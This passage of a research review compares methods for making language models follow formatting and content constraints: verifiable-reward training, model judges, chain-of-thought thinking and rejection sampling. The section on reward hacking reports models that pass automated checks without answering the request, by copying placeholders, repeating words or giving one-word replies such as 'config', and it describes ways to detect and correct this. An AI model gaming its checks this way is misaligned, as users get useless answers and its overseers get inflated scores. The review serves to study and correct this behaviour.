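GRPO did better in all four comparisons. It led by 9 to 10 points on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data, but by only 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench. IFBench has 300 prompts, so 1.3 points is about four prompts, and GRPO's advantage on unfamiliar constraints is much less certain.

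Matching the prompts also hides one of RLVR's strengths, which is that it can learn from harder prompts by rewarding partial success. A DPO pair requires a fully valid answer, and each of the five models produced one for only 6% to 26% of prompts. Over half of these valid answers were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% were to prompts with five, so the shared prompts were mostly easy. This may be why GRPO reached only 30.6 on IFBench here but about 45 with the full training data.

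### Does training teach or draw out?

A higher score after post-training could mean that the model has learned something new, or that it now does reliably what it could already do occasionally. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 64 answers to each IFEval prompt from two models before any reinforcement learning. The chance of at least one success was over 20% higher than the chance of success in a single try. Reinforcement learning then raised the single-try score of one of the models, Tülu 3 after SFT, from 68.4% to 84.5%. If the 20% means percentage points, that model could already pass more than 88% of the prompts within 64 tries, so the training may only have made it more reliable at what it could already do.

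The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model given 64 tries can often succeed by luck. A model with a 2% chance of obeying a prompt on each try would succeed at least once on about 73% of prompts, but few people would say it could already follow the instructions. The difference between teaching a model to follow instructions and drawing out an ability it already has is also partly one of degree, since GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the model's own replies.

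Results on tasks outside the training data give some support to the idea that post-training draws out abilities a model already has. Peng and colleagues trained a model only on single-turn English prompts, but it improved from 40.3% to 54.0% on the third turn of conversations in several languages, and from 33.2% to 54.7% on a test of obeying system prompts. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that training Command R7B on instruction-following prompts, with no maths data, raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of maths problems, by 2.0 to 2.6 points. That training can hardly have taught the model any maths, so it probably helped the model use what it had already learned.

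The experiments with different ranges of numbers suggest instead that training added a new ability. If the Tülu model could already obey limits on the number of sentences and only needed to do so more reliably, practice with one range of limits should have worked equally well for another. A more direct test would measure how often the model succeeds at least once in 64 tries, before and after training, on rules as hard as IFBench's word-level ones. If that figure stayed the same while single-try success rose, the training would have added reliability rather than a new ability.

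### Constraints that code can't check

Suppose the shop owner also wants the description to sound friendly. A short script can't check that, so Peng and colleagues' method, VerIF, uses both code and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B. The code checks length, format and keywords, which they call hard constraints. QwQ-32B checks all the others, called soft constraints, in a single pass. Each of the two checks gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their average. A friendly description that uses "steel" three times would fail the code check and earn 0.5.

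Before using these checks in training, the researchers tested how often each could pick the better of two replies. When the worse reply broke only hard constraints, code alone was right 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B alone 31.5%. When the worse reply broke only soft constraints, code was right 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Combining the two kept the strengths of both, but QwQ-32B is still a poor judge, since it picked the better reply less than half the time in both cases.

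Training with the combined checks raised Tülu 3's IFEval score to 84.5%. The score was 81.7% when QwQ-32B judged every constraint and 74.7% when the reward covered only the hard constraints. About 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, so the hard-only reward left out most of them, and its lower score is not a fair measure of how well code works as a checker. Waiting for QwQ-32B's judgments took up roughly 80% of each training step. A judge with seven billion parameters ran on one graphics card instead of eight, and the model trained with it scored 80.0%.

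Other developers use a rubric, a list of separate yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained one model to write rubrics and another to grade replies against them. Training with these models raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points on a benchmark with rubrics written by human experts. The trained grader also gave better results than an ordinary model told to act as a judge. *STAIF* (2026) proposes preference training for soft constraints and verifiable rewards for hard ones.

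### The constraint before the task

The IF-RLVR training that improved Tülu's constraint scores also lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5 to 21.3. AlpacaEval measures the general quality of replies by having a language model compare each one with a reply from a reference model. Tülu kept most of its knowledge, and its scores fell much less on tests with definite answers, from 84.3 to 83.2 on GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and from 68.7 to 66.4 on MMLU (exam questions).

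In an extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The answer must also have at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times, include four other words such as "shoulder", and highlight at least six sections. The trained model repeated the five required words in bold over and over and didn't address the pricing problem. When GPT-4.1 rated replies only on how well they answered the request, it also gave the model lower scores after training than before.

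Peng and colleagues report no such loss. Training raised Tülu's AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0. But they started from the version after SFT, which wrote much weaker answers than the version after DPO that Pyatkin and colleagues used. They may have found no loss partly because their starting model had little quality to lose. Both models ended at about the same level after training, and the complete Tülu 3 scored 39.9 in Peng and colleagues' tests. Their judge also rewarded style and content, which could have helped.

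An obvious remedy is to reward quality as well. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that scored each reply that had earned any reward from the constraint checks. A good enough score added 1 to the reward, and a lower one subtracted 0.5. This brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6 and left IFEval at 86.1, but IFBench reached only 30. They describe the instruction-following scores as "slightly lower", which is fair for IFEval, but on IFBench the model kept less than a quarter of the gain it had made without the reward model. This run was also shorter and sampled fewer answers per prompt, so the reward model may not account for the whole difference.

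### Passing the check without answering the request

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Guo and colleagues list four common forms in instruction following. A model may copy a placeholder from the prompt, fill a list with empty entries, repeat a word to reach a required count, or copy section markers without writing the sections. For example, if a prompt asks for a blog title in double angle brackets "like <<title>>", a model can pass by replying "<<title>>".

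To measure how often this happens, they wrote trap instructions that invite such shortcuts and didn't use the results in the reward, so that the model couldn't learn to avoid detection. The shortcut rate was 14.53% with ordinary checks and 7.60% when a second model also had to confirm that the reply fulfilled the user's intention. The traps make shortcuts unusually tempting, so the rate on everyday prompts is probably lower.

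*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found the problem in leading models too. Three models rated from 1 to 10 how well each IFBench reply answered the underlying request. All the leading models tested answered well when the prompt had no constraint. Quality fell when a constraint was added, and it tended to fall furthest in the models that obeyed the most constraints. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for its explanation in reply to one request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00.

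A high IFBench score may therefore partly reflect a tendency to follow constraints even when doing so makes the answer worse. This supports the earlier suggestion that some models score low because they prioritize the task over the constraints. But a lower quality score isn't always a sign of hacking, because some constraints make any answer worse, as with the recipe that can't repeat a word.

Comparing models before and after training gives better evidence that the reward is responsible. Yoon and colleagues ran IF-RLVR on Tülu 3 and on two small Qwen3 models, each with and without thinking. They compared IF-RLVR with their own correction, CALIF, and averaged the results over the five set-ups.

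| Training | IFBench prompts passed | Quality of the answer (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts that the model failed before IF-RLVR and passed afterwards, and by 1.26 points even on prompts that it had already passed. One prompt asked what a piece of code does and told the model not to repeat any word more than five times. The starting model passed with a sensible explanation, but after IF-RLVR it replied only "config".

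Many constraints are easier to satisfy in short replies. A model that picks an allowed word 95% of the time has a 60% chance of getting through ten words without a mistake, but only about an 8% chance of getting through 50. Compliance rose most and quality fell most on word-level rules, where replies also became much shorter. Shorter replies may also explain some of the Tülu model's large gain on those rules in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment.

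### How the correction works

Yoon and colleagues argue that the constraint checks measure only half of what a good reply needs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reply given the request and its constraints is proportional to the probability that the reply meets the constraints times its probability given the request alone. IF-RLVR rewards only the first factor. The reply "Config" therefore gets the full reward, even though it would be a very unlikely reply to someone who asked for an explanation.

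Simply rewarding the model for likely replies doesn't work. In a test on the smallest model, it learned to repeat predictable phrases. Its average reply grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

CALIF gives extra reward to replies whose likelihood falls within a range. For the mug, the starting model would first write one description under all three constraints and another under none. The software then measures each description's average per-token likelihood as a reply to the request without the constraints. The constrained description usually sets the lower limit and the free one the upper limit. During training, a new reply between these limits gets its normal reward plus a bonus of 0.1, as long as it meets at least one constraint. A less likely reply gets only the normal reward, and a more likely one gets no reward because it may be repetitive filler.

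The correction keeps answers as good as they were before training but removes more than half of the improvement in compliance. A stronger KL penalty removes nearly all of it. For the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left compliance at 23.0%, compared with 22.2% before training and 28.8% with CALIF.

CALIF also did better on three benchmarks that use rubrics to grade the whole reply. It improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while IF-RLVR did so in 14. This gives good reason to doubt that a higher IFBench score alone means better instruction following. All the models had eight billion parameters or fewer, so these results don't show whether the method works as well on large ones.

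### What laboratories train in practice

Large developers mix constraint training with other rewards but haven't settled on how to combine them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that had a separate stage of reinforcement learning for instruction following after SFT. That stage reused Pyatkin and colleagues' training data. In the same month, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reported that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in separate stages, which often made some abilities worse.

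*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a third arrangement. NVIDIA trained a specialist "teacher" model for instruction following and factual accuracy, with programs and model judges checking the replies. It added human preference data to prevent overfitting to the training tasks and preserve answer quality. The main model then wrote its own replies and learned to match the teacher's probabilities at every token, which gives much more detailed feedback than a single reward for the whole reply. But Yoon and colleagues cite Nemotron 3 Ultra as a model that obeys many constraints but gives weaker answers, so the preference data may not have been enough.

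OpenAI has used verifiable rewards to train models on conflicting instructions. In its training dataset *IH-Challenge* (2026), system instructions have the highest priority, followed by developer instructions, user instructions, and text returned by tools. OpenAI wrote each high-priority instruction and the program that checks it before generating the conflicting lower-priority messages, so the check stays valid whatever those messages contain.

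Mehta and Chen of Surge AI trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super on single prompts with expert-written rubrics. The share of constraints it met on IFBench rose from 72.3% to 76.8%, and its score on the multi-turn MultiChallenge rose from 58.3% to 66.6%. Surge AI sells this kind of training data, so it has an interest in the result, but other groups built both benchmarks. The judge had instructions not to accept a reply's own claims of compliance as evidence.

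The training also made the model much worse at one kind of constraint. When a prompt required each line to be further to the right than the one before, compliance fell from 56.9% to 33.3% across 72 attempts. The model now formatted its output more cautiously, more often putting the lines in a code block, whose unindented opening and closing markers broke the pattern. A user who depends on one particular format could therefore get worse results even though the model's average score improved.

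## Does more thinking before the answer help?

A model can also do better, without any change to its weights, by thinking before it answers. In the running-sum test, thinking greatly increased how many words a model could total in one reply. But most models followed simple rules about form and wording less often when experimenters told them to think first. Newer models do better, and their results suggest that the benefit depends on what the rule requires and on what the model has learned to think about.

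### What thinking can add

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all large language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do a lot of work in parallel, but when every step of a calculation depends on the one before, a model with 60 layers can do only about 60 steps in one pass, however long the prompt is. Each token the model generates becomes input for a new pass through all the layers, so 1,000 tokens of thinking allow up to about 60,000 steps in sequence.

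In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied how the number of thinking tokens affects which problems a transformer can solve. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer that answers immediately can't simulate every finite-state machine. A transformer can simulate all of them if the number of thinking tokens grows in proportion to the length of the input. Much slower growth adds little, while polynomial growth lets a transformer solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These theorems describe what a transformer could do with the right weights, but they don't show that training finds those weights or that satisfying a particular constraint requires the extra steps.

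Thinking before the answer should help a lot with rotas and exact lengths, but little with many other constraints, such as comma bans or titles. Even without thinking, a model runs a full forward pass for every token of its answer, and a comma ban requires only a local choice at each one. Thinking should matter more when the model needs a result before it writes the first word. It lets the model reject arrangements that fail for the Ana, Ben and Cleo rota, or draft an eight-word sentence and count the words, before it replies.

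### Telling a model to think

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether asking models to think improves compliance. Each of 14 models answered every prompt twice, once directly and once after being told to think step by step about the prompt's constraints. The prompts came from two benchmarks, IFEval and ComplexBench. ComplexBench has 1,150 prompts whose constraints can depend on each other, so failing one automatically fails those that build on it. When told to think first, 13 of the 14 models complied less on IFEval, and all 14 complied less on ComplexBench.

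The table shows the share of IFEval constraints that each of seven models met under loose scoring. For the last column, a separate classifier decided for each prompt whether the model should think.

| Model | No thinking | Told to think | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9% | 79.5% | 85.8% |
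| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 55.1% |

Llama 3 8B scored 16.2 points lower when it thought before answering, so it must have broken at least a fifth of the constraints it met without thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 0.4 points lower, equivalent to about two of the 541 prompts.

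The training behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in thinking mode doesn't explain why the model lost so little, because it scored 90.2% on IFEval both in that mode and when a prompt merely told it to think. DeepSeek-R1, which had much more training in thinking than DeepSeek-V3, scored 83.3%, a point lower than DeepSeek-V3 did when told to think. Built-in thinking had an advantage only on ComplexBench, and only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 69.0% with it, 67.0% when told to think and 69.8% without thinking. General strength doesn't explain the results either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat DeepSeek-V3 when neither model was thinking, but it lost 7.0 points when told to think.

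One likely reason for the losses is that the thinking was superficial. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, also found that telling models to think brought little benefit or did harm. The models mostly summarised the request, and their summaries could leave out important constraints. Qin and colleagues contrast this with mathematics, where a model has to work through the steps to reach the answer. A model can write a product description without preparation, so ordinary training does little to develop useful thinking about one.

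### What changed in the answers

Li and colleagues read all 541 pairs of IFEval replies and over 1,000 from ComplexBench, looking for cases where thinking changed whether a constraint was met. They found two common ways in which thinking helped and two in which it hurt.

Thinking helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON or wrapping a reply in quotation marks. It also helped with exact wording, especially where the instruction went against normal writing. In one example, a cover letter had to end with a sentence giving a phone number, with nothing after the number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop when it answered without thinking, but with thinking it reasoned that the number had to be the last text in the letter and left the full stop out.

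Thinking made the model worse at following instructions when it planned the content and neglected simpler rules, for example by exceeding a word limit or using capitals in a reply that had to be all lower case. It also hurt when the model added something that seemed helpful, such as an English translation after a reply that had to be in another language.

Even when a model makes a sound plan in its thinking, its answer may not follow that plan. When asked to name a fashion company, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided in its thinking that "Cipher" worked well, then proposed "Thread" in its answer, though this broke no rule.

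The two examples that Li and colleagues print in full to show thinking doing harm are less convincing than their examples of it helping. In one, the model has to write a hotel advertisement without commas, but first repeat the entire request, whose last sentence contains a comma. Without thinking, the model left that sentence out of its repetition and passed both checks, while with thinking it copied the sentence and failed the comma check. Taken literally, the two instructions conflict, and the failed reply arguably repeated the request more faithfully.

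The other example is an Italian haiku that also had to avoid commas. The haiku written after thinking has none, but Li and colleagues counted it as a failure because the thinking contained commas, which wouldn't matter to someone who uses only the final answer. Elsewhere, the paper states that scores depend on the answer alone, so this may have been an isolated mistake. If the checks often included the thinking, though, the scoring caused some of the measured drop. Llama 3 8B's drop of 16.2 points is probably too large for scoring to explain all of it, since extra text would make many of IFEval's constraints, such as minimum lengths and required keywords, easier to pass.

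### Does the instruction fade from view?

Another possible explanation is that thinking puts a long stretch of the model's own text between the instruction and the answer. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring the model's attention to the words that state constraints, which they had GPT-4o mark in each prompt. For each token of the answer, they averaged the attention weights on those words across layers, then compared the results with and without thinking.

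Attention to the constraints was usually lower after thinking, and it dropped more when thinking made the answer worse. The published examples come from two small models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.

Part of this fall is automatic. The attention weights at each step add up to 1 across everything the model has read, so extra text leaves less for the prompt. If the mug prompt has 40 tokens and attention is spread evenly, each prompt token gets 1/40 of it at the start of a direct answer, but only 1/400 after 360 tokens of thinking. The measure would drop by 90% even if the model used the instruction just as well. If the thinking restates "use 'steel' exactly twice", the model can also attend to that copy, which the measure doesn't count.

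Attention to the constraints fell more in the cases that got worse. This is better evidence, because the model had been thinking in both groups, but it still doesn't show that lower attention caused the failures. Testing that would require raising attention to the constraints during the answer and seeing whether compliance recovered.

Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of a model's thinking and its effect on compliance. The values for 13 models ranged from −0.18 to 0.15. This suggests that distance from the instruction isn't the main problem, because longer thinking should then do more harm. The two most negative values, both on IFEval, came from small Qwen models that had learned to think by imitating DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. These two correlations are weak, but they are consistent with a study of models that think at much greater length.

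*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions while solving mathematics problems. Models that were better at the mathematics often followed instructions less reliably. Training on long examples of thinking, or with reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, often reduced compliance, especially when the output was longer. Simple changes partly restored compliance, but the models then solved fewer problems.

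The length of the thinking may not be the cause here either, because models tend to think longer about harder problems, where every kind of mistake is more likely. The training could matter more. If a model is rewarded only for a correct final number, training doesn't discourage it from ignoring a rule about how to present that number. This would also explain why training a model to think doesn't by itself make it better at following instructions.

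### Thinking only when it helps

If thinking helps with some prompts and hurts with others, a model could think only when it's likely to help. Li and colleagues tried two ways of choosing. In the first, the model read the instruction and predicted whether thinking would help, but models predicted yes too often. Three Llama models scored exactly the same on IFEval as when they always thought, which suggests they chose to think on virtually every prompt.

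The second method used a classifier, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained separately for each model. Li and colleagues compared each model's answers to half of the prompts with and without thinking, and trained the classifier to recognise prompts where thinking had led to better answers. They tested it on the other half. The classifier restored much of the performance that the models had lost by thinking. Llama 3 8B's score, for example, rose from 59.0% to 69.7%.

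However, Llama 3 8B scored 75.2% with neither thinking nor a classifier. Of the 13 models with published IFEval results for this method, ten did worse with the classifier than without thinking, though the comparison is inexact because the classifier's results cover only half of the prompts. On ComplexBench, using the classifier and not thinking at all worked about equally well. A perfect classifier could never do worse than the better of always thinking and never thinking, so these classifiers must have made a fair number of wrong choices. For simple constraints and models like these, switching thinking off would have used less compute and usually worked at least as well.

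Qwen2.5-7B was a clear exception. It scored 68.8% with the classifier, 63.6% without thinking, and 57.7% with thinking on every prompt. Thinking must therefore have helped on a substantial number of prompts, even though using it on all of them lowered the average.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Many newer models let the user switch built-in thinking on or off. Comparing the two settings isolates the effect of thinking better than comparing two separately trained models. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both settings on IFEval and on IFBench, whose constraints are harder and less familiar. The table gives the share of constraints met under strict scoring.

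| Model | IFEval, off | IFEval, on | IFBench, off | IFBench, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 84.5% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.3% | 86.9% | 29.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.9% | 89.0% | 29.9% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 88.4% | 92.5% | 38.5% | 57.6% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 53.4% | 56.4% | 16.7% | 17.9% |

In the three Qwen3 models, thinking slightly lowered the score on IFEval and raised it on IFBench. This fits the prediction that thinking helps most when a constraint needs working out, but simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Let *p* be the success rate without thinking, *r* the share of failures that thinking repairs, and *b* the share of successes that it breaks. The success rate with thinking is then

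*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *b*.

When *p* is high, thinking has few failures to repair and many successes to break. For Qwen3-14B, a repair rate of 11% and a break rate of 2.3% reproduce both results almost exactly, a small loss on IFEval and a seven-point gain on IFBench. Thinking could therefore have the same repair and break rates on easy and hard constraints and still look harmful on one benchmark and useful on the other. Results for each type of constraint would help separate the two explanations. If thinking helps where there is something to compute, the gains should come mostly from rules about counts and lengths, even among constraints the model fails equally often.

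Thinking reduced the failures of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, by 35% on IFEval and 31% on IFBench, net of any new failures it caused. The model had little room to improve on IFEval, so thinking must break far fewer easy constraints in this model than in the models Li and colleagues studied.

The model's generation may not be the only reason. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is larger than the Qwen3 models in the table and, unlike them, uses only part of its network for each token. Among the Qwen3 models, the loss on IFEval shrank from 2.0 points to 1.0 as size increased. Thinking also lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on MATH-500 from 96.0% to 91.0%, which seems odd because thinking usually helps most in mathematics. Some answers may have reached the length limit before they were finished, and the same limit could have reduced the benefit on IFBench too.

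Microsoft built Phi-4-mini-reasoning for mathematical reasoning. Thinking raised its score by 11.2 points on MATH-500 but by only 1.2 points on IFBench, which tests instruction following, so its skill in math did not carry over well to following instructions.

### More effort on easy questions

Some models have several levels of thinking, usually called effort settings, so a tester can vary the amount of thinking without changing anything else. Kelly and colleagues varied these settings in Humanity's First Exam and found that extra thinking helped far less with images than with text and symbolic tasks.

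Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at its high setting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). According to press coverage of the exam, raising the model's effort from low to high added 17.4 points overall, 42.4 in mathematics and algorithms, and 3.1 in vision. If the 42.4-point gain is correct, the model scored at most 57.6% on the mathematical and algorithmic prompts at low effort. Most people find these questions easy, so a user who picks the low setting to save money may give up a lot of reliability.

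The small gain in vision makes sense if most mistakes on vision tasks happen when the model reads the image. Someone who miscounts the mugs in a picture won't correct the count by reasoning about the wrong number. Similarly, thinking can help a model plan around a word limit, but not if it has misread the limit.

The exam's mathematics and algorithms group includes "Constraint Satisfaction", so the group's gain of 42.4 points covers prompts about formatting rules and prohibitions. We can't tell from it how much those prompts improved. The group has 13 families of constraint prompts, along with eight on manipulating symbols by rule and three on arithmetic, and the theory predicts the largest benefit for those last 11. Even if the group contained nothing else, those 11 families could account for as much as 45.8 points, more than the whole gain, without any improvement on the constraint prompts.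 A breakdown by category would show how much the constraint prompts improved, although with 13 families the estimate would be rough.

### Training a model to think about constraints

If models only paraphrase the request when they think, one remedy is to reward thinking that leads to compliant answers. Qin and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning. They started from ordinary user requests and added constraints, including some that applied in sequence or only under certain conditions. As in VerIF, code checked some constraints and a second model checked the rest.

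An answer that met every applicable constraint earned 2 points, and one that met none lost 2. An answer that met only some earned the share it met, so the mug description with three uses of "steel" would earn 0.67. The jump from 0.67 to 2 strongly rewards fixing the last remaining mistake. Another point depended on whether the model kept its thinking separate from its answer.

These rewards alone wouldn't ensure that the thinking was useful, because a model can earn them with a good answer that doesn't depend on its thinking. Qin and colleagues therefore also had the model answer each prompt without thinking. If every answer with thinking earned a lower reward than every answer without it, they skipped that prompt in training. This keeps the model from learning from the most clearly harmful thinking, but the filter is lenient, because a prompt stays in training if the best answer with thinking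 at least matches the worst one without it.

The method also trains the model to imitate expert answers because Qin and colleagues, like Yoon and colleagues, were concerned that rewards for constraints can favour answers that pass the checks but read badly. Imitation also gives weak models examples of organised thinking to start from. On seven benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 11.74% and performed about as well as one with 8 billion.

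That improvement reflects practice at constraints and imitation of experts as well as better thinking, so it doesn't show how much the thinking contributed. Zheng and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained Qwen3-8B on 7,192 prompts in which the system prompt set a verifiable constraint. In half of the prompts, the user's message contradicted the constraint, and the model earned its reward by obeying the system prompt. They trained one copy with thinking and another without, then tested each the way it was trained.

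| Qwen3-8B | IFBench | IHEval, no conflict | IHEval, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no thinking | 29.0% | 78.8% | 25.1% |
| Untrained, thinking | 31.0% | 88.5% | 34.8% |
| Trained without thinking | 31.3% | 57.0% | 45.3% |
| Trained with thinking | 38.2% | 89.9% | 63.5% |

The copy trained with thinking did better on all three tests. The middle test, where the instructions agree, is the most informative. Training without thinking lowered that score by 21.8 points. The copy trained this way also scored only 77.6% on harmless requests in a safety test, against 97.6% for the copy trained with thinking. It seems to have learned to resist the user whether or not there was a conflict, while the copy that could think apparently learned to check for a conflict first. The second copy's thinking supports this. After training, it explicitly considered how the two messages related in 91.5%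 of conflicting IHEval prompts, up from 68.1%.

A prompt can also direct the thinking. Zheng and colleagues added a short hint telling models to think about how the system prompt and the user's message relate, and to give the system prompt priority. Without any training, the hint raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on conflicting instructions from 71.1% to 91.0%, but Qwen3-4B's only from 32.1% to 34.3%. Some of the improvement may come from the priority rule itself rather than from more relevant thinking.

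On IFBench, where there is no conflict to resolve, the hint added only 2.4 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and nothing for Qwen3-8B. A hint like this for the mug prompt might tell the model to list each constraint and decide how to meet it. But Li and colleagues' instruction to think about the constraints was similar, and it didn't prevent the losses in older models.

### Forcing the model to think for longer

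Zheng and colleagues found that longer thinking used more compute but did not significantly improve scores for the copy of Qwen3-8B that they had trained with thinking. They tested this on IHEval by replacing the marker that ends the model's thinking with the word "wait", which made it continue. They did this zero, one or two times for each prompt.

The researchers point out that Qwen3 already writes "wait" and reconsiders without prompting, so the extra text may only repeat checks the model has made. The task is probably also a factor. To resolve a conflict between a system prompt and a user, the model only has to notice the conflict and apply a priority rule, so further thinking can add little. Writing a rota for 18 employees would be a better test of extra thinking, because a model can keep finding and correcting clashes for much longer.

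This result is compatible with the gain for Gemini 4 Carbon. Moving from low to high effort lets a model finish work that the low setting cuts short, whereas forcing Qwen3-8B to continue adds text after the point where it would have stopped. The experiment also covers only one small model and at most two extensions. The easiest way to choose a setting is to try one's own prompts at each effort level and keep the lowest one beyond which compliance stops rising.

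## Does checking the answer and trying again help?

Extra thinking can improve a reply, but it can't guarantee that the reply complies. The shop owner could instead run a script on each finished description and ask for a new one whenever the script finds a comma or a third "steel". Researchers call this rejection sampling. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p* and the script makes no mistakes, the chance that at least one of *n* tries complies is

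1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.6, four tries give a 97% chance of at least one valid description. The owner can stop at the first one that passes, so they would generate about 1.6 descriptions per product on average.

The formula is too optimistic if failures cluster on certain prompts, as they do in practice. If the model complies 60% of the time on average across many products, but 5% of the prompts fail on every try, the other 95% must succeed about 63% of the time.

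| Tries | All prompts equally likely to succeed | 5% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 82% |
| 4 | 97% | 93% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 95% |

More tries can't raise the last column above 95%. Reasoning problems have a similar limit. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* reports that generating more answers stops helping once the number is large, and that some hard questions remain unsolved however many answers the model generates. But the model solved different questions at different temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is). If a prompt keeps failing, changing the temperature or the wording may therefore work better than repeating the same try.

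### Three remedies for unreliable models

Dong and colleagues tried three ways to raise scores on IFEval++, where a model has to pass all ten versions of a prompt. The first was to predict failures, so that software could choose a version of the prompt that the model is likely to follow. They tested predictions on 1,200 prompts, half of which Qwen3-8B had followed. Asking the model to rate its own confidence from 0 to 9 gave an AUROC of 0.549, where 0.5 is guessing. Measuring how familiar the prompt's wording was to the model gave 0.497. A probe on the model's activations reached 0.757, which is too low to rely on.

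The second remedy was supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B. Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, slightly lowered reliability. After training on new variants of IFEval's own prompts, the model passed all ten versions of a prompt in over 45% of cases, up from 34.8%. However, the training data excluded only exact copies of the test prompts, so the model was trained on prompts very similar to those in the test.

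Rejection sampling worked best. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B beat Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in the study, which had scored 71.0% with one greedy answer per prompt. This comparison favours Qwen3-4B, since Llama would presumably also have improved with three samples. Scores kept rising until about 12 samples. The later gains must come from prompts on which Qwen3-4B rarely succeeds, because if each sample had an independent 85% chance of passing, whatever the prompt, three samples would be enough to pass all ten versions 97% of the time.

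This method required three replies per prompt instead of one. Computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so three replies from a 4-billion-parameter model need about a sixth of the computation of one equally long reply from a 70-billion-parameter model. But Qwen3-4B, unlike Llama, generates reasoning before it answers, and long reasoning could easily eliminate this saving.

The result also assumes that the selector always picks a passing sample when there is one, because a prompt counted as passed if any of its samples passed the benchmark's Python check. Dong and colleagues suggest that a language model could extract the requirements from a prompt so that code can check them, but their experiment doesn't include the mistakes such a model would make.

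### When a model does the checking

Code can't check some requirements, such as a friendly tone, so a language model has to judge them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calls such learned evaluators proxies, whose validity depends on their training and use.

Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts a valid reply and *b* the chance that it accepts an invalid one. If the owner keeps generating replies until the judge accepts one, the chance that the accepted reply is valid is

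*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

This formula doesn't include the number of tries, so allowing more tries can't raise the result. With *p* = 0.6 and a judge that is right 73% of the time on both valid and invalid replies, the result is about 80%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) makes a similar distinction between coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct try, and selection, the choice of one answer to return. Coverage keeps rising with more samples, while selection reaches a limit.

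Judging each reply several times and averaging the scores reduces random errors, but not a consistent preference for the wrong kind of reply. The effect of a judging mistake also depends on when the judging happens. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) notes that a mistake in ranking finished answers affects only the final choice. But if software uses these judgments to discard half-written answers, or to choose which answers to combine into new ones, each mistake affects everything the model generates afterwards.

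### Asking the model to revise its reply

A model can also repair a failed reply instead of starting again. Elder and colleagues call this Instruction Boosting and tested several versions of it on prompts with two to ten instructions. In the version that uses the least compute, a judge model lists the broken instructions and the model rewrites the reply once to fix them. In the most effective version, the model writes five revisions and the judge picks the one that seems to follow the most instructions.

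Given ten instructions, Llama 3.3 70B followed 66% of them in its first reply and 70% when a judge chose among five revisions. Replacing the judge with the benchmark's own checking programs raised this to 75%. The judge was right only 73% of the time, which accounts for the difference. Even with perfect selection, the model still broke a quarter of the instructions, so its revisions limited the result more than the judge did. By the multiplication rule, a model that follows 70% of instructions follows all ten less than 3% of the time.

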